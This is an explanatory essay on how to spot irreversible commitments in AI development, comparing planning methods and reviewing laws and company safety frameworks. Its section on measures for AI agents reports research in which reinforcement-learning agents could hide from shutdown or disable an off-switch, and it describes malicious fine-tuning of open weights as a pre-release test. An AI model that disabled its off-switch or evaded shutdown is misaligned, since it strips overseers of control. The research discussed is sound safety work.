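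Training also involves tacit knowledge, which a long halt might erode as experienced researchers retired. Delegating work to a model weakens this effect, because the model's weights come to hold some of the researchers' skills. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting in about two hours. An engineer would normally have taken two or three days. A stored copy of Claude will still be able to do this after the engineers who can do it retire or forget how, as long as someone keeps the file and a machine that can run it.

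## How can an irreversible commitment be identified in advance?

Barnett's ratings rest on his own judgement, and he found no clear point of no return for any of his fifteen developments. Planners, mathematicians and AI researchers have devised more systematic ways to look for one. They first describe the situations that might arise and the moves between them, then work out which situations a first move would make unreachable.

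A small example makes the methods easier to compare. A developer has finished a new model and is planning the next three years. It can start with staged access, running the model as a service for approved customers, or with open release, publishing the weights immediately. In the table, staged access leads to the situation called Vetted, and open release leads to the one called Open standard.

| Situation | Where the developer can go next | What happens if nobody makes an effort |
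|---|---|---|
| Vetted: only approved customers use the service | Public or Withdrawn | Service misuse |
| Public: anyone can use the service | Vetted or Withdrawn | Service misuse |
| Withdrawn: nobody outside the company uses the model | Vetted or Public | Nothing changes |
| Open standard: most outside researchers build on the published model | Nowhere better, but constant repairs to other software keep misuse low | Lasting misuse |
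| Service misuse: criminals exploit the service | Withdrawn | Nothing changes |
| Lasting misuse: criminals exploit copies of the weights | Nowhere | Nothing changes |

The first four situations are acceptable and the two kinds of misuse are not. For simplicity, assume the developer can reach Open standard only by publishing now, because a rival's open model would otherwise soon become the standard.

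### Counting the acceptable endings

In 1972 the operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed comparing first decisions by how much freedom they leave. A plan commits a company only provisionally, whereas a decision commits it irrevocably. Managers therefore need to settle only the first decision now, and can ask which of the good endings it still allows. University of Cambridge's *Robustness Analysis* gives the measure as a ratio:

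```
robustness of a first move =
    acceptable end states still reachable after it
    ----------------------------------------------
              all acceptable end states
```

Staged access leaves three of the four acceptable situations within reach, so it scores 0.75. Open release leaves one, so it scores 0.25.

To apply the method, an analyst lists the possible sequences of decisions, estimates how each would turn out, and decides which results are good enough. *Viewpoints*, a set of comments in an operational research journal, restates this formally by measuring the performance of each sequence in each future environment, so an analyst can calculate a separate score for each future. For example, if attackers became much more capable, the endings Public and Open standard might both be unacceptable. Staged access would then leave both remaining acceptable endings available, while open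 release would leave none.

Croy objected that counting options is useless because their number is always practically infinite. Rosenhead's method avoids this problem by counting only acceptable end states at a fixed date, but the result still depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Suppose the analyst splits Open standard into three end states, according to whether the published model is used mostly in medicine, education or physics. There are now six acceptable end states, and each first move scores 0.5 because it leaves three of them. With five such subdivisions, open release would score 0.625 and the other move 0.375, although nothing in the world has changed.

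Rosenhead and Wong (2000) later revised the definition of robustness analysis and constructed new scores. Any plain count still depends on how the end states are divided, however, so someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a division that gives it. The score is most useful when one first move leaves open every end state that another does, plus others, because no way of dividing the end states can then reverse the ranking.

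### Weighing the endings

A count also treats an excellent ending and a barely tolerable one as equal. In 1979, the economist David Kreps offered a better way to combine endings in his theory of "preference for flexibility". He considered how people rank menus that they will choose from later. Someone booking a table for next week may prefer a restaurant that serves fish and steak to one that serves only fish, because they don't yet know which they will want.

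Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse than a shorter one it contains. He also assumed that if adding an item to a menu makes no difference, adding it to a longer version of that menu makes no difference either. Anyone whose rankings meet these conditions behaves as if they imagined several possible future tastes, found the best item on the menu for each, and added up the results. With probabilities written out, the rule is:

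```
value of a menu =
    sum over possible futures of
    ( probability of the future × value of the best option in it )
```

In the example, a first move gives the developer a menu of end states. Suppose that there is a 0.7 probability that attackers stay weak and a 0.3 probability that they become strong, and that the end states have these values:

| End state | If attackers stay weak | If attackers become strong |
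|---|---|---|
| Vetted | 10 | 8 |
| Public | 30 | −20 |
| Withdrawn | 0 | 0 |
| Open standard | 40 | −60 |

After staged access, the developer would choose Public in the first future and Vetted in the second, so the menu is worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 8 = 23.4 units. After open release, no choice remains, and the value is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10. Splitting Open standard into three equally good versions does not change the best payoff in either future, so the value stays at 10.

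The rule also shows which options are worth protecting. Withdrawn contributed a third of the robustness score for staged access, but it contributes nothing under this rule because Vetted is better in both futures. If strong attackers could also exploit the vetted service, lowering its value in that future to −15, the option to withdraw would be worth 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 units.

This calculation has the same structure as quasi-option value, so it also assumes that the developer will learn which future it is in and act on that knowledge. Kreps's theorem can't supply the numbers, because in it tastes are inferred from how someone ranks menus, and those rankings don't separate how likely a future taste is from how strong it would be. Two committees could therefore apply the rule correctly and still disagree about open release because they disagree about the attackers.

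### Where disaster is still avoidable

Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed, doesn't need such values or probabilities. An analyst specifies the possible states, the moves between them and a set of acceptable states. The analyst then uses the theory to find the viability kernel, which is every state from which some policy could keep the system within the acceptable set forever.

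In a small graph, the analyst can find the kernel by elimination. They start with all the acceptable states, remove any from which every possible move leads outside the remaining set, and repeat this until no more can be removed. No state is removed in the example, so both first moves pass. The developer can stay in Vetted or Public by monitoring its users, in Withdrawn by doing nothing, and in Open standard as long as the repairs continue.

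Suppose defenders can keep up with the repairs for only two years. The analyst then splits Open standard into two states, one for each year. The second-year state leads only to Lasting misuse, so the first round of elimination removes it. That leaves the first-year state with no acceptable successor, so the next round removes it too. Open release is now a point of no return, even though two acceptable years would follow it.

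*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) adds distinctions that the kernel leaves out. It is about how people might keep the Earth's climate and ecosystems in a desirable condition, and it describes humanity as a boat on a river with sunny and dark stretches. The boat drifts unless people row, and in some places the current is too strong to row against. The paper's main regions apply equally well to the developer.

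| Region | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Stays acceptable without any effort | Withdrawn |
| Glade | Needs effort, but people can reach a shelter without passing through anything unacceptable | Vetted, Public |
| Lake | People can stay by constant effort, or reach a shelter only by passing through something unacceptable | Public, if withdrawal would badly disrupt hospitals |
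| Backwater | People can stay by constant effort, but can never reach a shelter | Open standard |
| Dark upstream | Unacceptable now, but people can still reach a shelter | Service misuse |
| Trench | People can never reach anything acceptable again | Lasting misuse |

States are upstream if people can reach a shelter from them, and downstream if the best they can reach is a backwater. People can move from upstream to downstream but not back, so open release puts the developer downstream permanently. Worse regions lie further down. In an eddy, people can return to acceptable conditions again and again but can't stay there. In an abyss, they can return only a limited number of times before they end up in a trench.

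Heitzig and colleagues also group states by whether people can move freely among them. They call such a group a port, and a state that people can leave but never re-enter belongs to a rapid. The developer's starting point belongs to a rapid because withdrawing the model can't erase what outsiders learned from using it. Vetted, Public, Withdrawn and Service misuse form one port because the developer can get from any of them to any other. The developer can therefore leave Service misuse, even though it is a bad state to be in.

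This analysis doesn't show that staged access is better, because a backwater may be a pleasant place. Heitzig and colleagues mention a "machine world" in which people control nature in minute detail and live well, but have changed the ecosystem so much that they can never stop managing it. They use the term "port dilemma" for a choice between a more desirable place and one that leaves more routes open. Citing Kreps, they say flexibility matters in this choice because people may be unsure what they will be able to do later, or what they will want.

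A lake poses a different dilemma. If hospitals rely on the public service, the developer can either keep monitoring it indefinitely or accept months of disruption to reach safety. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes lakes where people can postpone that choice forever from lakes with a deadline. If the monitoring will stop working in two years, the developer faces a deadline, and the choice will be made by default if the developer keeps postponing it.

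A state belongs to the kernel if people could act to stay safe from there, even if they would not actually do so. Only a shelter remains safe without continued action, so there is good reason to ask whether a given plan ends in one.

The amount of calculation also grows quickly as variables are added. Kittel and colleagues automated the calculations for a model with three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Their algorithm divides the range of possible states into cells. With 100 divisions for each variable, three variables give a million cells and six give a trillion. Variables without an upper limit, such as economic output, and processes that run at very different speeds need extra mathematical treatment, and a model of AI development would have both. For now, an analyst would do better to draw a rough graph with a dozen states than to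 attempt a detailed simulation.

### When each policy stops working

Most policies last for a while and then need replacing. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to plan for this, using a simplified version of water management in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta as its example.

The planner first sets objectives, which in the Dutch case were no floods for a century, a shortage of fresh water no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature. The planner then develops scenarios. In the Dutch scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population falls to 12 million or grows to 24 million. For each possible action, the planner identifies the adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which the action no longer achieves the objectives. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's sell-by date,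 which varies between scenarios.

The planner draws the results like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends when the action would fail, and interchanges show where people could switch to another. In an illustrative map, the current policy fails after four years. Two of the four possible replacements work for the rest of the century, a third fails within about five years, and the fourth needs replacing in only one scenario. A decision-maker can see that choosing the third would soon force another decision.

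In the Rhine case, the existing plan was likely to suffice for about 30 years, and improvements could add roughly ten. The study also found a connection between floods and drought that someone planning for only one of them might miss. As the sea rises, engineers can either let the IJsselmeer, a large freshwater lake, rise too so that it still drains by gravity, or keep it at its present level and install large pumps. The pumps prevent floods just as well, but choosing them rules out raising the lake to store extra fresh water for droughts.

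For the developer, the map might look like this, with invented dates:

| Policy | Stops working after | Switches that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Public, with monitoring | 12 to 24 months | Vetted, Withdrawn |
| Vetted, with monitoring | 30 to 48 months | Withdrawn |
| Withdrawn | No known date | Vetted or Public, if the danger falls |
| Open standard, with repairs | 18 to 36 months | None |

As the last column shows, the developer can change policy if monitoring of an immediate public service fails, but under open release it has no options left if the repairs fail. A developer that compared only the dates might miss this difference and prefer open release because it lasts longer.

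The map also shows how early a decision has to be made. Suppose the board would take three months to approve restricting the public service, and the restriction would then take six months because customers would need to find alternatives. Since monitoring might fail after 12 months, the board would have to start its discussion in month three, when everything still appeared to be working.

Dutch planners came to prefer starting with the conditions under which a defence would fail, rather than the date. In 2006, new national climate scenarios forced officials to update strategic plans based on the old ones. A finding that a dike will be too low once the sea rises by a certain amount remains valid when the forecast changes. AI forecasts change far more often than climate scenarios, so AI developers have more reason to work this way. For instance, they could record that monitoring will fail once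 attackers can split a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests, and let whoever has the latest evidence estimate when that will happen.

Finding these conditions would be much harder for AI than for dikes, because engineers understand water far better than anyone understands how attackers will use a new model. Haasnoot and colleagues also call their Rhine study a first, tentative test, and quote an earlier warning that no short-term result can prove a planning method works.

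### Measures for AI agents

AI researchers have tried to automate the search for irreversible damage, so that an agent would avoid it without a list of everything it mustn't break. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning. A designer who rewards an agent for crossing a room quickly may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase in its way. Researchers address this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent changes its surroundings too much.

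The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent could still get back to where it started. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act. An agent that has broken one vase therefore has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. They propose measuring how many other states the agent has made harder to reach:

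```
penalty = average over all states of
          max( 0, reachability if the agent had done nothing
                  − reachability now )
```

Reachability runs from 0 to 1 and is lower for states that take longer to reach. In one test world, an agent must push a box out of its way. The penalty is higher for pushing the box into a corner, where it would stay forever, than for pushing it along a wall, because the corner cuts off more states. But the penalty is also an average over states, so dividing some states more finely can change it, as it changed Rosenhead's score.

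Designers also need to choose carefully what they compare the present with. If they compare it with the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, for example, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it. If they compare the present with a world where the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

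Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

```
adjusted reward = reward − λ × ( total change in ability to achieve the extra goals
                                 / total ability if it does nothing )
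```

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the agent could earn 10 units on each of two extra goals if it did nothing, and breaking a machine would reduce one of these to 4. The change is 6 out of 20, or 0.3. With λ at 0.67, an action that earns a reward of 1 but breaks the machine is worth about 0.8 (1 − 0.67 × 0.3), so a slower route that earns 0.95 and breaks nothing is better.

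Designers don't have to guess which goals will matter. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random, and as few as five were enough to discourage the side effect they were testing for. Their explanation is that the same damage hinders many goals, so an agent that stays able to pursue a random selection will probably stay able to pursue the right one. This supports keeping options open even when nobody knows which ones will be needed.

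The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could hide from the people trying to switch it off and incur no penalty, since it can achieve more while running than when switched off.

Even so, the basic version failed a test with an off-switch. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch before it was shut down. Disabling it at the first step incurred a penalty of only 1 unit, because the agent compared that action with doing nothing, which would still have let it disable the switch at the second step. A comparison with actual shutdown would have given a penalty of about 250. The test is a small example of step-by-step evaluation.

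One remedy is to simulate what would follow if the agent then did nothing for several steps. Krakovna and colleagues note that Turner's group makes this comparison at a single later moment and so misses any later effects. Krakovna's group instead adds up the effects over all future steps, but doesn't claim to have solved the problem, since there may be bad incentives that nobody has tested for.

Choosing λ is also difficult. If it is too low, the agent causes damage, and if it is above 1 in these grid worlds, the agent never finishes its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ as the agent works and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit is useful when people can repair the mistakes. But an agent that kept the rate to 1 per cent over 10,000 actions could still cause 100 undesirable outcomes, and the limit helps little if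 the first of them is permanent.

These measures also track what the agent can still do, whereas the concern about delegating AI research is that people will lose abilities. If an agent gradually became the only one to understand a company's code, its human colleagues might lose abilities while its own barely changed. A designer could try to include the colleagues' abilities in the extra goals, but would first have to find a way to measure them.

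### What cannot wait for better advisers

People who expect highly capable AI soon sometimes argue that most hard problems can wait. If the AI is trustworthy, it will solve them better than people could today, and if it isn't, the other problems won't matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) provides a test for finding the exceptions. It asks two questions:

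1. Will the problem arise before AI can help to solve it?
2. Will the chance to act disappear before then, even if the problem itself comes later?

If both answers are no, people can reasonably wait. For example, searching by hand for new drugs can wait, because an AI that speeds up drug discovery would soon achieve far more than the early effort. But people who want power might use fairly capable AI to seize a country before much better AI exists. The better AI would then belong to them, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

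MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a chance to act may disappear early, partly because rules can set precedents. The main treaty on outer space has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so rules that governments adopt soon for mining asteroids could later shape claims to other star systems. Treaties also take years to negotiate. Chief executives often stay in office for years, so whoever is in charge when the technology arrives may have been appointed long before.

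The third reason is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. They could then agree that the winner will share, but they would have to do so before either has won, because the winner would no longer have a reason to sign.

As for the second question, the developer's chance to make its model the open standard will disappear within months, so it can't leave that decision to a much better adviser in two years. The test shows that waiting is also a decision, but not that the developer should publish. By contrast, the developer can postpone the choice between Vetted and Public for as long as monitoring works.

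People can sometimes turn an urgent decision into one that can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send spacecraft to settle other star systems, at least for a time, so that people can first use advanced AI to think about how to govern those star systems. Preparing early can also make good advice available sooner, for example by changing procurement rules so that officials can use the best models.

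The test depends on forecasts of when problems and advisers will arrive, and people disagree widely about both. It also assumes that decision-makers will listen. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for their loyalty. A decision that looks safe to postpone may not be if the people who will later be in charge are likely to ignore advice.

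### Rehearsing the reversal

All these methods depend on someone's belief about which moves are possible, and for many AI decisions people could check that belief directly. Paz recommends that governments treat AI policies as provisional and, from the start, build in ways to revise or withdraw them. But a withdrawal clause that nobody has tried gives little assurance that the policy can be withdrawn.

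A company that delegates its research to a model could have one team work without it for two weeks each year. Suppose the team normally completes 20 tasks in that time with the model and 12 without it. A year later, it completes 34 with the model and still 12 without it. The share it can do alone has fallen from 60 to about 35 per cent, but only because the model has improved, not because the team has lost skill. If the team completed only 8 without the model, the company would know that it was becoming less able to return to working without it. This test would measure how well staff could resume the work, which is missing from Anthropic's published data on its own staff.

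A rehearsal like this makes reversal look somewhat easier than it would be, because the team knows the date in advance and can ask colleagues who still have the model for help. Rehearsing with the whole company would be more informative but much more expensive. For some decisions, such as publishing weights, nobody can design a rehearsal. This is one of the clearest signs of an irreversible commitment, and it is easy to check.

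The company should also name the person who would order the reversal, and a deputy. OpenAI's rule for pausing after an unexplained alert works partly because it doesn't require a meeting. If a withdrawal needs the consent of the chief executive, the board and a major investor, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, it will happen only about half the time. The move from Public to Withdrawn looks the same on the graph however many people have to approve it.

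It also helps to ask who would resist a reversal, what they would lose and whether they could block it. Before a launch, there may be few such people. Two years later, they might include hospitals that use the service, firms that resell it and employees whose shares depend on its revenue. Some would have good reasons to object, since a sudden withdrawal could harm patients. The developer can prepare for this, for example by writing notice periods into contracts and helping hospitals keep a second supplier. Asking the same questions each year would show whether opposition was growing faster than the developer's ability to deal with it.

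### Warning signs

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts, the facts to watch, from triggers, the signpost values that should prompt action. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a trigger for the start of very rapid AI progress, because a series of modest advances might never persuade everyone that something serious was happening. Their example is the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers.

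That threshold is less precise than it sounds, because it can be measured in different ways. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code but leads only about a quarter of its research and development, so Anthropic is well past the halfway mark by the first measure and well short of it by the second. A trigger therefore needs an agreed measure, preferably taken by someone other than the developer.

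Good signposts also change early. Disasters are too rare to reveal a trend, so a water manager who waited for floods would learn slowly. Near misses, the share of alerts that nobody reviews, and the time it takes to repair a fault provide more frequent evidence.

But sensitive warnings produce false alarms. Suppose that in any month there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has become dangerous, and that a monthly test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. The test will sound an alarm in 11.6 per cent of months, and only about 16 per cent of those alarms will be real. If the developer acts only when a second, independent test agrees, about 62 per cent of its responses will be justified, but it will miss 19 per cent of dangerous models instead of 10 per cent.

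Acting on an alarm that is probably false can still make sense. If ignoring a real danger would cause a loss of 60 units and a short pause a loss of 1, a 16 per cent chance of danger easily justifies the pause. But staff who have seen five false alarms in a row may ignore the sixth, so a better test both improves detection and makes staff more likely to act on an alarm. It also helps to start with responses that cause little disruption, such as restricting new accounts while someone investigates.

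Setting a trigger correctly requires some idea of where the danger begins. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that complex systems can change abruptly and that the effects may spread quickly through connected systems. It recommends that policymakers keep gathering evidence about what AI can do and how it affects society, and notes that prominent AI frameworks already provide for revision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, calls its risk management framework a "living document". But regular revision works best when problems grow gradually. If a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 60 per cent reliance on a system, there is a one-in-five chance of having crossed it by 20 per cent. The absence of visible problems at that point is useful evidence only if the effects of crossing the threshold would appear quickly.

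The results also depend on what people count as acceptable. In one of the climate models that Heitzig and colleagues examine, people can influence how much carbon the land holds. Without management, the system settles at a certain level. If the minimum acceptable amount is below that level, there is a shelter around the level where the system settles. If the minimum is slightly above that level, the shelter disappears, although the physics is the same.

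The developer's graph behaves in the same way. Suppose a health ministry considers withdrawal unacceptable because patients depend on the service. Withdrawn was the only shelter, so Vetted and Public become backwaters, like Open standard. Staged access still scores higher than open release, by two-thirds to one-third, but neither now leads to a state that is safe without constant effort. A security agency that feared the model more than its withdrawal would keep Withdrawn as a shelter and might judge Open standard unacceptable. The ministry and the agency could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about which decision was irreversible.

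## Do existing rules and company policies assess sequences and reversibility?

Several government and AI company rules already mention irreversibility, or something close to it. Most of these rules concern irreparable harm, and hardly any concern irreversible decisions. Most also apply to one project or model at a time.

### Dams, leases and a railway

The oldest of these rules is the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA). Before a federal agency takes a major action, such as building a dam, it must consider the environmental effects. If these are likely to be significant, it must publish a detailed statement that describes any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources. In 2023, Congress narrowed this duty to federal resources. Agencies often meet it with a short passage about the fuel, steel and land that a project will use up.

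Courts have used the phrase to decide when an assessment is due. In the 1980s, two federal appeals courts considered oil and gas leases in national forests. They held that signing a lease committed nothing irretrievable if the government could still forbid all drilling later. If it could only attach conditions to the drilling, it had to finish the assessment before signing. By this test, a developer keeps the right to refuse use of its model when it offers the model as a service, but gives up that right when it publishes the weights.

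Courts also stop agencies from splitting a project into parts that each look harmless. In a 1985 case, the Forest Service had assessed a logging road in Idaho without assessing the timber sales it was meant to serve. The court found that neither the road nor the sales made sense without the other and ordered a combined assessment. If the road had been built first, the money spent on it would have become an argument for the logging.

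The Supreme Court has since limited how far an assessment must reach. In May 2025 it ruled on an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the court held 8–0 that the agency assessing the railway did not have to consider upstream and downstream projects separate from it in time or place, which here meant oil wells and refineries. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) adds that an agency may also leave out the effects of projects it has no control over, and that courts must give agencies substantial deference.

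Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* says the ruling "breaks little new ground", because earlier precedents had already limited what courts could demand. The rule against splitting one project into parts still seems to apply. But more now depends on whether two developments count as one project, and judges will usually accept the agency's answer. For example, an agency can approve a railway without assessing the wells that the railway makes profitable.

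NEPA requires an agency to report an irreversible commitment but does not forbid one. It also covers only the environmental effects of federal actions, so it might apply to a data centre on federal land but not to a company's decision to train a model there.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. The government describes typical impacts at Level I as "reversible and brief" and at Level IV as "irreversible" and "perpetual". Higher levels have stricter requirements, including more outside review and a human who makes the final decision.

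This is a rare case of a government rating reversibility on a scale, but the rating affects the overall level less than the descriptions suggest. The level depends on the total score, and the answers about reversibility and duration contribute only a few points. A system with irreversible effects could therefore receive a middle level if it scored low on everything else.

The questionnaire is also mainly about the person affected by a decision. If a department wrongly refuses a benefit, the impact may count as reversible because the department can pay the money later. This is separate from whether the department could still process claims by hand after using the system for five years.

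Departments have to update the assessment when a system's functions or scope change, so it reflects some of the system's history. But it doesn't cover the combined effect of several systems. Suppose one system sorts visa applications by difficulty, another flags possible fraud, and a third decides who gets an interview. Each might get a moderate score, even though an applicant whom the first wrongly marks as difficult may then do worse with the other two.

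### The European code and the single incident

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to developers. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists features that help make a risk "systemic", meaning large enough to affect society as a whole. These include being hard to reverse, causing harm quickly and tending to set off further harms.

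That last feature makes the code closer to path evaluation than most rules are, because a developer has to consider what a harm might lead to. Signatories must also keep assessing a model throughout its life, including after release. But the code uses difficulty of reversal only to help identify which risks to study. It does not set a higher standard for a release that nobody can withdraw, and each developer assesses only its own models.

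California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Twenty separate incidents that killed three people each would cause 60 deaths and still fall outside the definition. A slow loss of public influence over the economy would also fall outside it.

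OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets the European and Californian laws, and the framework covers both laws' categories together. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and to some internal use where a model might get around human oversight. It therefore leaves out much of what happens while OpenAI is still deciding whether to release a model.

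### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out which dangerous abilities the company will track, how it will test for them, and what it must do when a model has them. The company tracks an ability if the resulting danger is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

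A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it immediately or if there is no feasible way to repair it. This is broader than a test of irreversibility, because a sudden harm counts even if people could later recover from it. But a slow harm counts only if it is beyond repair, and a gradual loss of human influence may look repairable for years.

The same revision dropped persuasion from the tracked abilities. OpenAI wrote that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that it would handle the rest through other policies. That description is reasonable, but it leaves open who would notice if a long series of models, each acceptable on its own, damaged public debate.

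The framework does better on AI that speeds up AI research, which OpenAI tracks partly because the danger could be irremediable. The top level, called Critical, applies if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and does so for several months. This threshold measures the whole research programme rather than one model. It is also a lagging indicator, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the company could confirm it only after months of very rapid progress.

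Under OpenAI's framework, publishing a model's weights triggers a new review if the existing one would no longer reasonably apply, and testers should then account for the possibility that outsiders will retrain the model. But the framework does not require a separate assessment of how hard the release would be to undo, or stronger evidence when undoing it is impossible.

For Critical abilities, the 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company had not specified any at the time, and it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level.

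Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI found that a new model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Some training and testing met its new security standards, but a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until their systems had been upgraded. The article also reports that OpenAI planned to update the framework to connect its safeguards across training and release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and set out the safeguards required. Its link for the framework led to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

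This satisfied the rule if the new safeguards were good enough, but the framework did not define "good enough". OpenAI had to set that standard when it already had a Critical model and a strong commercial reason to continue. A standard written in 2025 might have been less accurate, but nobody could have tailored it to Astra.

### A baseline that moves

Many policies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available. The assessment then depends on the baseline, the situation assessors compare the model with.

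OpenAI uses two kinds of baseline. To decide whether a danger is "net new", it compares the model with tools available without frontier AI, such as those available in 2021. Its first level of concern for biological weapons also uses tools from 2021. Because this baseline doesn't change, a model that helps an amateur make a known biological weapon counts as dangerous even if earlier models could do the same.

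The other baseline can move, because OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities (High is the level below Critical) without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 had a moving baseline in its definitions, because it reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model would no longer fit that category once another company had a model that enabled the same scenario.

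A moving baseline can let total risk grow without limit. Suppose the models already available create a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year, and a rule lets any company release a model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the current risk.

| Releases so far | Yearly risk from all models | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | | |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
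| 2 | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

After ten releases the risk has tripled, even though every company has followed the rule. This is worse than the case of the developer with twelve releases, where the risk stayed constant, because here the risk in each later year is also higher. If the baseline were fixed and the limit were 0.5 points above it, the third release would fail. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that the company that happens to come third is refused for a model no riskier than the two before it.

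OpenAI's conditions prevent the simplest form of this problem, because a company that always stays more protective than the worst competitor can't start a race to the bottom. But it can still weaken its safeguards as competitors weaken theirs, and the least careful developer then determines how low everyone's safeguards may go. The clause also has no rule for restoring safeguards if that developer improves.

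### The case for comparing

People who defend marginal-risk clauses point out that withholding something already available prevents little. If a rival's model will help an attacker, a refusal only sends the attacker to the rival. It also turns away security researchers and biologists with legitimate requests, who may switch to the rival too. A policy that ignored this could block a lot of legitimate work while preventing almost no harm. The estimates of how soon open models catch up support this argument, since they suggested that withholding weights often gains only months.

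This seems right when the dangerous ability is already in published weights, because nothing a careful developer does will remove it. The argument is much weaker when the rival offers the ability only as a service.

Suppose a rival's badly protected service causes 10 units of harm a year, and a second developer publishes weights with the same ability. Attackers already have the service, so the added risk on the day of publication is close to zero. A year later, the rival repairs its safeguards. The harm would then have stopped, but it continues because attackers can use the published weights. If defences take another four years to catch up, the publication has caused 40 units of harm. A comparison under the clause leaves out this harm because it uses the risk from the rival's service at the time of publication, which was temporary.

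An assessor could avoid this mistake by recording how long the baseline is likely to last, and by treating dangers in the baseline as permanent only if nobody can withdraw them. OpenAI's conditions do not require this, though the first, on overall risk, could be read to include it.

### Testing a model before publishing it

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as malicious fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, which anyone with the weights can do. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields.

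For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with web browsing. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. They then compared the results with those of other models.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI had rated below the High level in both fields and whose weights it had kept private. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to publish.

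The design suits an irreversible step much better than an ordinary test would. A company that controls access to a model can test how the model behaves with its safeguards on. Once the model is published, others can modify it, so a test needs to cover what they could turn it into. The researchers tested this while they could still withhold the model.

However, they could test only with the methods of 2025. Someone may later find a better way to train the model, connect it to stronger tools or combine it with newer models. The Preparedness Framework therefore treats any single attempt to measure a model's abilities as a lower bound, and it commits OpenAI to reassess as techniques improve. If a reassessment raises concerns, OpenAI can add restrictions to a hosted model, but for gpt-oss it could only issue a warning.

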